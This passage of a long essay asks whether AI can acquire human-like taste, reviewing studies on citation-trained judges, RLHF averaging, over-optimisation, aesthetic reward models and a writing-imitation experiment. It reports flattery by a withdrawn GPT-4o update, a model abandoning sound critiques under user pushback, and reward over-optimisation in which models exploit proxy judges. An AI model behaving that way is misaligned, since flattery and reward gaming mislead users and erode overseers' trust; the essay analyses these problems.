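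Tong and colleagues tried to rule out some of these explanations. They tested the judges on 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same academic and came from the same subfield and the same three months, and on 245 pairs with closely matched topics. Training still improved the two Qwen3 judges by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points, so neither a famous author nor a popular topic can explain all of what they learned. The researchers accept that such checks can't remove every bias, and that some important papers attract few citations at first. The 2025 papers in this study had been collecting citations for less than 19 months, far less than the centuries in which Hume's classics outlasted fashion.

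Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object to citations for different reasons. Citations build up over years, depend on the prestige of the journal and the authors' networks, and aren't available to a reviewer deciding whether an idea is worth pursuing. They think the decision about which journal publishes the work is a better record. They sorted journals in eight social sciences into four tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited", and reduced each article to a short pitch containing only its question and theory. They then fine-tuned models on a few thousand pitches per field, each labelled with its journal's tier.

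Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best model in each field scored between 55.0% in public administration and 85.5% in psychology. In management, the best model scored 59.2%, while the 48 journal editors and editorial board members whom Gong and colleagues recruited averaged 36.2%. A majority vote among them was right 41.6% of the time, excluding ties.

The test measured how well the model and the editors could identify which tier had published an article, so the model's better score doesn't show that it has better taste. The model had seen thousands of labelled examples, while the editors had only a pitch with no methods or results, and about three of them voted on each pitch. The model learned how journals behave collectively. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that it may have inherited the journals' preference for incremental work and dominant schools of thought.

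The editors barely agreed about which tier a pitch belonged to. Gong and colleagues explain the result by arguing that a field can have consistent standards that no individual member can apply reliably, because thousands of noisy decisions average out over the years. If so, the archive could be a better source of taste than a few paid raters. A model trained to reason its way to the right tier reached only 40.3%, which was worse than showing it labelled examples. This fits Sibley's view that people learn taste from examples.

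Eleven leading general-purpose models averaged only 31.1% on the management pitches, and the format of the question explains much of the difference between this and GPT-5.4's good performance on citations. When Gong and colleagues showed models two pitches and asked which was better, GPT-5.2 was right 78.7% of the time, compared with 84.3% for a fine-tuned model. The general models could pick the better pitch fairly well but misjudged the cutoffs between journal tiers, and six of the eleven never put a pitch in the bottom tier.

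Both kinds of record describe a community. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such aggregated signals don't capture an individual researcher's taste. There is no agreed alternative either. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) identifies the lack of clear signals for learning and evaluating this kind of judgement as the common problem in this area. Whoever trains the model therefore has to choose a record, which determines whose preferences the model learns.

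The records may also become less human. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models chose which papers to cite from a given set. Models from different companies shared preferences that experts choosing from the same papers didn't have. The experiment doesn't show how much these preferences affect published articles. But if researchers let models pick their references, a judge trained on future citations will partly learn the taste of earlier models.

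### How long old judgements stay useful

The judge built on Qwen3 was trained on citations to papers from 2024 and earlier, and it did just as well on papers from 2025. This seems to be good evidence that a model can keep up for at least a year without new human judgements. To check that the underlying model hadn't already been trained on the papers, Tong and colleagues also tested the judge on 194 pairs from September to December 2025, after Alibaba had released that model. Training still raised accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4%.

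The judges built on older models did worse on recent papers. Alibaba released the Qwen2.5 models in September 2024, and the largest judge built on them scored 81.5% on the main test but only 73.9% on papers from 2025. The next largest fell from 79.9% to 72.5%. These judges had trained on the same citation data as the newer ones. The comparison is imperfect, because the two sets of test pairs aren't identical and the Qwen2.5 models without this training also did slightly worse on the 2025 papers. But a plausible explanation is that the Qwen3 models were pretrained on more recent text, which covered what researchers were working on by 2025. If so, a judge does need to be kept up to date with its field, and pretraining on newer text can do some of this.

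Gong and colleagues found a clearer decline over a longer period. They trained a model on management articles from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on articles published after June 2025. It scored 46.7%, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent articles. The older model put about 50% too many pitches in the top tier, which Gong and colleagues attribute to rising standards as journals received more submissions. The older model still beat the editors' majority vote. They conclude that the pattern the model learned still holds even as standards change, so developers will need to retrain these models periodically.

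This is evidence that AI systems need continuing human feedback, because the newer journal decisions are new human judgements, but not that they need raters to provide it. Editors will keep accepting and rejecting papers whether or not anyone trains a model on their decisions, which a developer can collect for almost nothing.

### From picking ideas to having them

So far the models have only chosen between ideas that people had. Tong and colleagues also used their smaller judge, with 4 billion parameters, to train a model that proposes ideas. The generator receives the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up study. It does this several times for the same paper, and the judge compares every idea in the group with every other. The reward for an idea is its win rate:

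r_i = (1 / (G − 1)) × Σ_{j≠i} s(o_i, o_j)

Here G is the number of ideas in the group, and s(o_i, o_j) is 1 if the judge prefers idea o_i to idea o_j and 0 if it doesn't. The generator wrote eight ideas at a time, so an idea that beat five of the other seven had a win rate of 5/7, or about 0.71. Training then made ideas with high win rates more likely. This method avoids having to give each idea an absolute score, which nobody knows how to do.

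After training on 4,000 papers from the first seven months of 2025, the larger generator's ideas beat those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. When the starting papers came from later in the year, its ideas won 83.0% of the time. Training also raised its average win rate against three leading general-purpose models from 30.3% to 54.2%.

Three language models, rather than people, judged these ideas by voting on which one in each pair would be cited more. Tong and colleagues defend this by showing that the same three-model vote picked the more-cited paper in 84.4% of pairs of real papers. But the people who wrote those papers weren't trying to please a judge, whereas the generator was trained to do that. Its win rate shows that it learned to write abstracts that look highly citable to language models. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the ideas' actual impact is unknown because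 nobody has carried out the proposed studies.

Much of the improvement did not depend on citation training. When Tong and colleagues replaced their judge with the same 4-billion-parameter model before its citation training, the resulting generator still beat its untrained version 73.0% of the time, and 70.5% of the time on later starting papers. Training the judge on citations therefore added roughly 9 to 13 points to these win rates.

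Language models may be unreliable judges here. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) rewrote 600 research ideas in 15 ways. Some rewrites changed only the style, while others removed substance or added flaws. Model judges gave the more substantial version a higher score only 50.4% of the time. A solid idea in plain language beat a weak one in grand language 55.4% of the time. These judges scored ideas one at a time, which may be harder than comparing two, but a generator trained to score well with such a judge could easily learn to write grandly.

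Human reviewers were less impressed by models' ideas. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave language models the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. They measured how similar the proposals were to papers published in the same areas in 2026, and compared this with how similar those papers were to one another. The proposals reached about 26% of the papers' level of similarity in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas. The models often identified the problems that researchers went on to study, but seldom the specific approaches.

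A proposal that doesn't match what other people go on to do may still show good taste, because everybody else may have missed the idea. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked experts to review the models' proposals and real papers without knowing which was which. The experts rated the proposals below the papers, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in how likely the work was to succeed. Proposals that resembled no human paper did worst. The study covered general-purpose models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so it doesn't show how a generator trained on citations would have done. But it suggests that reading the whole record of a field isn't enough to produce good work in it.

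Judging machine-made ideas may also require judgements that the record doesn't contain. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked scientists to rate hypotheses that language models had generated from the scientists' own papers, and 6,749 replied. The general-purpose models tested as judges agreed with the scientists at best weakly, with correlations no higher than 0.35. The researchers then trained a reward model on the scientists' ratings. In biology, it predicted which of two ideas a scientist would find more novel 69% of the time, while the best-known general reward models performed close to chance. For comparison, conference reviewers agree with one another about which of two papers is better 61% of the time.

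This is a point in favour of raters. Nobody had judged these ideas before, so new ratings had to supply the judgements to learn from. But Bao and colleagues didn't test a judge trained on citations, which might also have worked.

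## The case that tuning to raters creates the gap

A pretrained model can continue a ghost story, a legal notice or a limerick in roughly the right style, because its training text contained many examples of each. Preference tuning then pushes the model towards whatever raters tend to choose. Some critics blame this step for the blandness of AI output. If they are right, tuning creates much of the gap between AI and human taste, and more ratings of the same kind could widen it.

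These critics can accept that the standard of taste comes from people, but they object to what training does with people's answers. Their case rests on four mechanisms: averaging, quick ratings, over-optimisation and a tendency to please users. Fixing one may not help with the others.

### Averaging

Suppose 60% of raters prefer poems in style A, 40% prefer style B, and the reward model learns this perfectly. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds, ln(60/40) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Suppose also that the language model wrote each style half the time before preference tuning. The ideal tuned model multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/β), so the odds of A over B become

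1.5^(1/β)

With β at 1, the model writes 60% of its poems in style A, matching the share of raters who prefer it. With β at 0.1, the odds of style A over style B rise to 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the model writes 98% of its poems in style A even though 40% of raters prefer style B.

The problem in this example arises without anyone making a mistake. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that it remains even if the reward model represents human preferences exactly. They call the extreme case "preference collapse", in which the tuned model practically ignores what a minority wants.

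They also identify a bias that comes from the starting model. If β is still 1 and the raters are the same, but the model began by writing style B 90% of the time, the odds of A over B after tuning are 1.5 × 1/9, or 1 to 6. The model then writes style A only 14% of the time, although most raters prefer it. Lopsided starting points seem to be common. When Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of answers with Llama-2-7B, the starting model often assigned nearly all of a pair's combined probability to one answer.

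Averaging can even favour a style that is nobody's favourite. Suppose a third of raters love rhyme, a third love free verse and a third love prose poems, and everyone's second choice is a plain, competent poem. The plain poem beats each of the other styles in two-thirds of comparisons, because only that style's admirers prefer it to the plain poem. If the other three styles tie, the plain poem's score is ln 2 higher than theirs. If a model wrote all four equally often before tuning, then after tuning with β at 0.1 it would write the plain poem 99.7% of the time.

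Whether this is a fault depends on why the raters disagree. If style A is better and 40% of raters chose carelessly, a good writer should always use style A, and a low β corrects for the raters' errors. If the raters have different tastes, a low β suppresses a legitimate one. The raters' choices between two poems don't show which explanation is correct.

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual distance penalty with a term that rewards the model for spreading its probability over more answers. Their theory guarantees that the ideal tuned model then matches the reward model's preferences. Their first version could produce nonsense, including one answer that kept repeating the word "thank". A second version, which applied the new term only to text that was plausible under the starting model, brought two models 29% and 41% closer to the reward model's preferences than standard tuning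 did.

### Quick ratings and showy writing

The blogger nostalgebraist criticizes the fiction of DeepSeek's R1 model in his essay *Hydrogen Jukeboxes*. He borrows the poet Allen Ginsberg's term "eyeball kick" for a flashy phrase that grabs attention at once. Scott Alexander discusses the essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten and quotes several examples from R1 and from an experimental OpenAI model trained to write fiction. In one, a jar of laughter shatters and a character finds the sound "pooled on the floorboards like liquid amber". In another, a woman finds her shadow coiled under the kitchen table like a snake made of smoke.

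Alexander blames tuning to the choices of raters with little training. A line about laughter fermenting in the cracks sounds literary until a reader asks what it means, so a model can win many quick comparisons with twenty or thirty impressive words and a formula for joining something abstract to something concrete. His account is plausible, but he says only that developers "likely" trained both models this way, and he has no ratings to show that raters preferred these phrases.

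Alexander's best evidence comes from a school examination. He quotes a Kenyan writer whose prose resembles ChatGPT's, and who learned to write for a forty-minute composition test that could decide a child's future. Pupils opened with a proverb and memorised lists of "wow words", so the people in their essays strode purposefully instead of walking. Alexander suggests that pupils and examiners with limited English, under pressure to sound clever or reward cleverness, arrived at the same style as the models. If so, hurried marking can produce this kind of prose without any AI.

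A second reading, which Hume recommended, might expose such lines, but it wouldn't catch repetition across stories, which is much of what annoys people about AI fiction. Another critic, Coagulopath, says anyone who has seen about ten samples of R1's writing can recognise it on sight. A rater who compares two of those samples can't know that the same whispers and echoes appear in the other eight. So even if raters judge every pair soundly, the model could still end up writing the same story every time.

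Raters also seem to prefer the familiar. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that they tend to favour answers to which a pretrained model assigns higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would share this bias, and collecting more of the same data wouldn't remove it. This fits nostalgebraist's complaint, since shadows, rivers and heartbeats are among the most conventional images a writer can use.

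### Over-optimisation

Researchers would need people to rate outputs repeatedly during tuning to find where over-optimisation begins. Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this expense in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by using a "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled the comparisons, and the researchers trained other reward models on those labels. They then tuned language models to score well with the trained reward models and checked the results against the gold model.

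The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, even as the imitation's score went on rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

gold score = d × (a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model, whose score is set to zero. The constants a and b depend on the size of the imitation reward model and the amount of data it learned from. Under the formula, whatever their values, tuning to about 2.7 times the distance of the peak brings the score back to zero, erasing all the gains from tuning.

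Larger language models scored better overall, but they peaked at about the same distance and showed a similar gap between the two scores. The usual penalty on distance didn't measurably improve the gold score a model could reach at a given distance, so in this experiment it was no better a safeguard than stopping early.

Later work extended the finding to methods that need no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's choices in place of human judgement and found that the same formula described the rise and fall with half the typical error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse, which suggests that the models weren't merely learning to write the longer answers raters often prefer.

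It is still hard to predict where the peak will be. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the 2022 experiment as its closest empirical precedent. It analyses separately how far a model moves during tuning and how much preference data its developer has, and presents accurate scaling laws as a future goal. A developer can't use any of these formulas to work out how far to tune a model for poetry, where there is no gold model. The developer has to keep showing new poems to readers and stop tuning when readers start to like the poems less. Even someone who thinks preference tuning does harm therefore has a reason to keep asking people during training.

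### Requests for ugly pictures

Image generators offer a cleaner test, because researchers can compare a generator with a version of it tuned to produce attractive pictures. *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, a position paper by Guo, Qian and colleagues at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examined what happens when a user asks for a picture that most people would dislike. The researchers had a model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to request qualities such as blur, poor lighting or a bleak mood. In one case, a table set with food and drink became a fragmented scene of smudges and warped objects. Ten image generators then drew a picture from each version of each caption.

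The researchers first tested reward models. They gave each model an ordinary picture, an intentionally unattractive one, and the request for the unattractive one, then recorded which picture the model scored higher. A large vision-language model judged which picture fitted the request better, and its judgements agreed well with those of human checkers.

| Model | Training | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
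| HPS | Human preferences | 83.5% |
| HPSv2.1 | Human preferences | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | Human preferences | 38.1% |
| MPS | Human preferences | 70.6% |
| ImageReward | Human preferences | 76.2% |
| PickScore | Human preferences | 85.1% |
| CLIP-L | Matching images to text | 91.3% |
| BLIP-L | Matching images to text | 96.5% |

HPSv3 did worse than guessing. For the table setting, it gave 10.43 to the neat picture that ignored the request and 6.50 to the blurry one that followed it. CLIP-L and BLIP-L, which had no preference training, usually chose correctly, so the requests weren't too difficult to understand. Several of the reward models had started from models of this kind. Because the unattractive picture was usually the right answer, a model could score well just by favouring unattractive pictures. But on a measure that allows for this, where guessing scores 0.5, BLIP-L scored 0.89 and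 HPSv3 0.39. HPS also got steadily worse at this task over its three versions.

Tuning had a similar effect on some of the generators. Guo and colleagues measured how much a picture's conventional appeal, as scored by HPSv3, fell when the user asked for something unattractive. It fell by 3.2 points for Flux Dev but only 1.1 for DanceFlux, a version of Flux Dev tuned partly on an aesthetic reward model. About 64% of the time, the picture DanceFlux made for such a request fitted it no better than its ordinary picture did. Tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore cut the fall from 5.2 points to 2.8, although the tuned version wasn't reliably worse at following the requests.

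Results from two of the generators suggest that preference tuning needn't have this effect. Developers at Krea tuned Flux Krea to their own taste instead of a general standard, and it responded to the requests more than Flux Dev did, with a fall of 4.4 points in appeal. Krea's team has argued that averaging people's tastes gives a compromise that makes nobody happy, like the plain poem that was everyone's second choice. But Flux Krea also began from a less processed model, which may explain its flexibility. Google's Nano Banana made attractive pictures by default, and their appeal fell by 9.4 points when the user wanted something else.

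The reward models also gave low scores to famous art. HPSv3 scored Munch's *The Scream* at 5.23, while attractive AI-generated images typically score between 10 and 15. Some reward models scored a collection of about 10,000 real artworks lower than pictures from early image generators. Guo and colleagues accept that this may be partly because the reward models were trained mainly on photographs and AI images. A generator tuned on these scores would still learn to avoid the styles that score low.

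Guo and colleagues argue that only the requests for unclear images could count as asking for a technical defect, and that photographers use blur to suggest motion or feeling. An attractive picture, which most people would like, is a reasonable guess when a user hasn't said what they want, but it is a mistake when they have asked for an ugly one. Guo and colleagues call this mistake "reversed alignment", because the system pulls the user's request towards the developer's preferred look.

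### Pleasing the user

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it, because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, May 2025) reports that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

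The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users who tried it in a test liked it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the favourable results and released the update. It later said this was the wrong decision.

Here, additional human feedback seems to have made a model worse. Unlike the hurried raters in Alexander's account, the users weren't necessarily careless. A person may enjoy praise for a bad poem and press the thumbs-up button. The developer then learns that the person liked the praise, but not whether the poem was good.

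Alberto Romero, who writes The Algorithmic Bridge, argues that the need to please users will prevent AI from ever having taste. He thinks people show taste more by what they reject than by what they admire, citing Tolstoy's boredom with Shakespeare and Nabokov's scorn for *Finnegans Wake*. He also thinks people with taste stick to their judgements when others object. Romero says a model that tells one person it prefers spring and another that it prefers autumn doesn't like either season.

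Companies that sell one assistant to everybody choose agreeable models because few customers would pay for a harsh critic. Romero imagines a man who happily tells his AI that he loves a new film and gets a 5,000-word essay on why he is a failure. He grants that nothing intrinsic to AI rules out taste, and that a machine might acquire it if commercial pressures no longer governed its makers. His argument therefore supports a gap that lasts as long as the commercial incentive does, but not his stronger claim that AI will never have taste.

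The incentive may be weaker than he thinks. Literary magazines and record labels attract customers by having a definite taste, and an AI company could offer several models with different tastes, or one that adapts to each user. A model could also hold a firm opinion about a film without insulting people who enjoyed it, just as editors can reject a manuscript politely.

Romero also says he sent his essay to Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, which found five flaws in it and then withdrew all five when he argued back. He says the objections were poor, so a good critic might have withdrawn them too. A better test would be whether a model abandons a sound judgement when the user is displeased but gives no reason.

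### How much variety tuning removes

If tuning makes models bland, their answers should vary less afterwards. The best-known evidence that models give similar answers comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended requests, collected 50 answers per request from each model, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. On a scale where 1 means identical, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models from Alibaba's Qwen family produced the same sentence.

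Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, think these figures exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, about 0.11. But any two answers to the same request will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains.

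Neither team compared the models with people. Schaeffer and colleagues asked in their analysis how 43 of the original models had responded to a request for a metaphor involving time, and found that 90.2% of the answers used a river. People have also compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and nobody knows how often they would do so in the same test. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants but couldn't use it as a baseline, because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

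Jiang and colleagues didn't compare models before and after tuning, and they leave the cause of the similarity open. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the same model through each stage of training. They used Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish the intermediate versions. They collected 16 answers to each prompt across 15 kinds of task. The table shows how the answers' variety in meaning changed, as a share of the pretrained model's variety.

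| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |

Tuning removed about two-thirds of the variety, but most of the loss came during supervised fine-tuning, which involved no ratings. The Think version lost the most at that stage, and its training examples were reasoning traces from only two other AI models. The Instruct version was trained on a wider range of sources and had more variety left for preference tuning to remove. Some of its preference data also came from a GPT model's judgements. These results are a serious problem for the view that human raters are entirely to blame, since much of the sameness seems to come from training models on one another's writing.

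Tuning also removed some variety that wasn't worth keeping. On the creative-writing task, the pretrained model's 16 stories amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones, compared with about 2.6 for the fully tuned models. But a model acting as judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time. Versions that skipped both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning kept almost all of their variety in stories but won about half of their comparisons. Random text is varied too, so a fall in variety can mean that a model has stopped making mistakes or that it has become dull.

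*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared model-written story endings with human ones to find out what kind of variety goes missing from fiction. Four successive versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continued stories that had been cut off partway through. Most of the stories came from *The New Yorker*, and others from writing workshops and a self-publishing site. Human writers often stay with one subject for several sentences and then jump to another, while the models moved on in more even steps. For the *New Yorker* stories, this unevenness was 8% below the human level in the pretrained model's continuations, 15% below after supervised fine-tuning and 22% below at the end of training.

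So more than a third of the final shortfall existed before any tuning. Tuning added the rest, although part of the change at supervised fine-tuning may come from a change in how the researchers prompted the model. Tuning also replaced surprise, curiosity and conflict with neutral emotion, and made continuations of the three kinds of story much more alike in style. The *New Yorker* stories lost the most because they started furthest from the model's usual style. This fits the critics' argument, since an average style does the least harm to writing that was already close to average.

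*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that tuning makes a model's writing more predictable but barely shifts its choices towards predictable text when it acts as a judge. If so, some of the damage may affect what models write more than what they can recognise, and a tuned model might still pick the better story from a set even if it would seldom write it.

The lost variety may also be recoverable. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet who is known for startling images and avoids clichés. Among the answers they could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, though the number of distinct ideas didn't reliably rise. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that further supervised fine-tuning can bring a model's variety closer to that of the text it is meant to imitate, whether the model started out too uniform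 or too varied.

### What better raters would fix

Defenders of preference tuning can reply that the gap comes from low-paid raters and crude ways of combining their answers. If hurried, untrained raters caused it, experts with more time, such as Surge's poets, might close it.

Expert raters would probably help most with eyeball kicks, because a poet who reads a line twice is more likely to notice that it means nothing. Expert readers do disagree with lay readers about AI writing. But the developer would also have to change the task, because experts who saw only two stories at a time would miss the tricks a model repeats. They could penalise repetition if they compared ten stories from one model with ten from another.

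Averaging would still be a problem with better raters. If 60 out of 100 poets prefer style A for good reasons, the formula gives style A 98% of the output when β is 0.1. In their other experiment, Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each answer and found that reward models, which give each answer a single score, tracked the average rating less well where the raters disagreed. A developer who wants to serve both groups of poets has to raise β, use a different training objective or give different readers different models.

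Better raters would delay over-optimisation, because a reward model trained on more careful judgements should remain a good guide for longer. But it would still be an approximation, and enough tuning could exploit its errors. Fresh ratings of the tuned model's latest outputs would reduce this risk but not remove it.

OpenAI already had better raters in the case of flattery. Its expert testers noticed that something was wrong with the GPT-4o update before the release, but the company released it because the users in its test liked it.

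## How far tuning has closed the gap in writing, humour and moral judgement

If tuning has made AI writing bland, readers should prefer human writing in blind comparisons. Sometimes they do, but the result depends on who is reading and how the model was tuned. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports the most informative experiment so far, in which trained writers competed with language models at imitating famous authors.

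### Fifty authors to imitate

With the help of five doctoral students in English literature, the researchers chose 50 authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Junot Díaz. For each author, they picked a passage and prepared a detailed summary of its content. Twenty-eight writers earned $75 an excerpt for turning the summaries into excerpts of up to 450 words in the author's voice, using 20 other passages and a description of the author's style as a guide. Nearly all the writers were taking or had finished a master of fine arts (MFA), the standard American degree for creative writers. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all models from 2024, received the same instructions.

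In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on books by 30 of the authors, all living. They bought each author's complete works, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o summarise each passage. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to produce each passage from its summary. They excluded the test passage from the training data.

The 28 writers also judged the excerpts, though never their own, alongside 516 general readers with college degrees. In each comparison, the judges saw a human excerpt and an AI one without being told which was which. In some comparisons they chose the better-written excerpt, while in others they also saw the author's original and chose the excerpt closer to its style. The readers made 10,920 judgements. The table shows how often they chose the AI excerpt, as estimated by the paper's statistical model.

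| Model | Quality, trained readers | Quality, general readers | Style, trained readers | Style, general readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 19.3% | 62.1% | 32.0% | 52.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 43.3% | 59.7% | 38.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 19.3% | 50.3% | 16.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on the author's books | 57.8% | 69.9% | 74.1% | 80.3% |

When the AI was only prompted, trained readers strongly preferred the human excerpts, while general readers thought the AI excerpts were better written. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI excerpts.

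### What an odds ratio of 1.87 means

Chakrabarty and colleagues report their main results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 75% chance means odds of 3. An odds ratio is one set of odds divided by another, and here a ratio above 1 favours the AI. For quality, the ratio among trained readers rose from 0.13 with prompting to 1.87 after fine-tuning, and among general readers it rose from 1.82 to 5.42. For style, the ratio among trained readers rose from 0.16 to 8.16.

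It is tempting to read 1.87 as meaning that trained readers chose the AI excerpt 1.87 times as often as the human one, which would be 65% of the time. The true figure is lower because each judgement enters the analysis twice, once as a win or loss for the AI excerpt and once for the human excerpt. If the AI wins a share p of the comparisons, its odds of winning are p/(1 − p) and the human excerpt's odds are (1 − p)/p. Dividing the first by the second gives

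odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

The square root of 1.87 is about 1.37, and 1.37/2.37 comes to 58%.

The squaring also exaggerates the results for prompting. The paper describes six- to eightfold preferences for human writing, but trained readers chose the human excerpt in about 73% of the quality comparisons, or roughly 2.7 times as often as the AI one. In a companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), human writing won 82.7% of comparisons with prompted AI, while fine-tuned AI won 62% of its comparisons with human writing. Those figures count the majority verdict of the expert judges in each comparison, which pushes them further from 50% than counting individual choices does.

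The trained readers' 58% is a modest lead, and the paper's 95% confidence interval is 52% to 64%. The figure comes from 270 judgements of only 30 AI excerpts. Each fine-tuned model wrote one excerpt, which the researchers paired with three human ones.

### Why trained and general readers disagreed

Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that general readers mostly gave flow, organisation and clarity as their reasons, and often said that an excerpt was easier to follow. Trained readers discussed narrative voice, imagery and syntax, and how these served the piece's meaning.

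One of the Díaz passages shows what bothered the trained readers about prompted AI. In the original, a man whose fiancée has caught him cheating takes her to a beach in New Zealand, and she walks along it alone. Gemini's version has "the sand stretching out like a metaphor for the distance between you", an eyeball kick that fails on a second reading. All three trained readers who compared this version with a human imitation for style chose the human one. They complained of sentimentality, overworked metaphors and a narrator who explained what they should conclude. When three trained readers compared the same human imitation with the fine-tuned model's version, all of them chose the AI version. They liked its slang and how it left things unsaid.

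Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The higher Pangram's confidence that a prompted excerpt came from AI, the less likely trained readers were to choose it. Cliché density explained about 16% of this link, and all three stylistic features in the study together explained about 25%. General readers didn't penalise detectable AI writing in the same way.

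Trained readers also agreed with one another more than general readers did about the quality of the prompted excerpts. They scored 0.41 and general readers scored 0.08, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. General readers leaned towards AI as a group but hardly agreed about which excerpts were better. After fine-tuning, trained readers' agreement on quality rose to 0.67. They mostly agreed on the winner of each pair, and the winner was somewhat more often the AI, so their 58% doesn't mean that they found the excerpts hard to tell apart.

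For general readers, then, prompted AI had no quality gap to close. Preference tuning may explain this, since OpenAI had tuned GPT-4o on ratings, and ordinary raters may like similar writing to ordinary readers. But the experiment didn't include a version of GPT-4o without preference tuning, so it can't show how much the ratings helped.

### Learning from finished books

The second round of training was supervised fine-tuning on finished work, and nobody rated the models' excerpts during it. It raised GPT-4o's win rate for quality among trained readers from 19% to 58%, although the two figures come from different sets of authors and pairs. Like the citation experiments on research papers, this result supports the view that AI can learn taste from what people have already produced, but it is much weaker support for preference tuning.

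Fine-tuning also didn't require many books. The researchers had two usable books by Tony Tulathimutte and 22 by Haruki Murakami, but the amount of text they had for an author had no detectable relation to how well the model did. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of $81 per author, slightly more than a human writer's fee for a single excerpt.

Training a separate model for each author also avoids averaging. A model trained only on Díaz's books isn't tuned to a compromise between people who like his profanity and people who don't. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the polite tone of prompted GPT-4o to its post-training, the tuning that follows pretraining, and note that the version trained on Tulathimutte's books became ribald and somewhat profane. This change fits the critics' claim that general-purpose tuning suppresses writing that some people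 would dislike. It also suggests that the model hadn't lost the ability to write this way, or could recover it quickly.

If matching human taste means producing short pieces that people like at least as much as a trained writer's, the experiment is evidence against a permanent gap. It is also evidence that models don't need continuing ratings, at least when the target is an existing author's style. But the taste still came from people, who wrote the books and decided which authors were worth imitating. GPT-4o had also already been through preference tuning, so the result doesn't show that a model could reach this level without any ratings.

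It also doesn't show that the models had a standard of their own, because they received both the author to imitate and a summary of what to write. A model that could write like Kazuo Ishiguro on request might still be unable to judge when that would be a good idea.

### Limits of the experiment

Sounding like an author turned out to be different from writing well. Readers preferred the AI's imitation of Ishiguro 94% of the time for style but only 49% of the time for quality. For Tulathimutte, they preferred it 18% of the time for style and 55% for quality. These figures combine both groups of readers and are smoothed to allow for the small samples. Each is based on 72 comparisons, only nine of them made by trained readers.

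The contest somewhat favoured the fine-tuned models. They had trained on the author's complete works, while the human writers had 20 sample passages, though they may already have known the author's books. The researchers also generated a new excerpt if the model left out part of the summary or copied from the original, and they used GPT-4o to correct the fine-tuned models' grammar and inconsistencies. Human writers might also have won a few more votes with a second attempt and a copy-editor.

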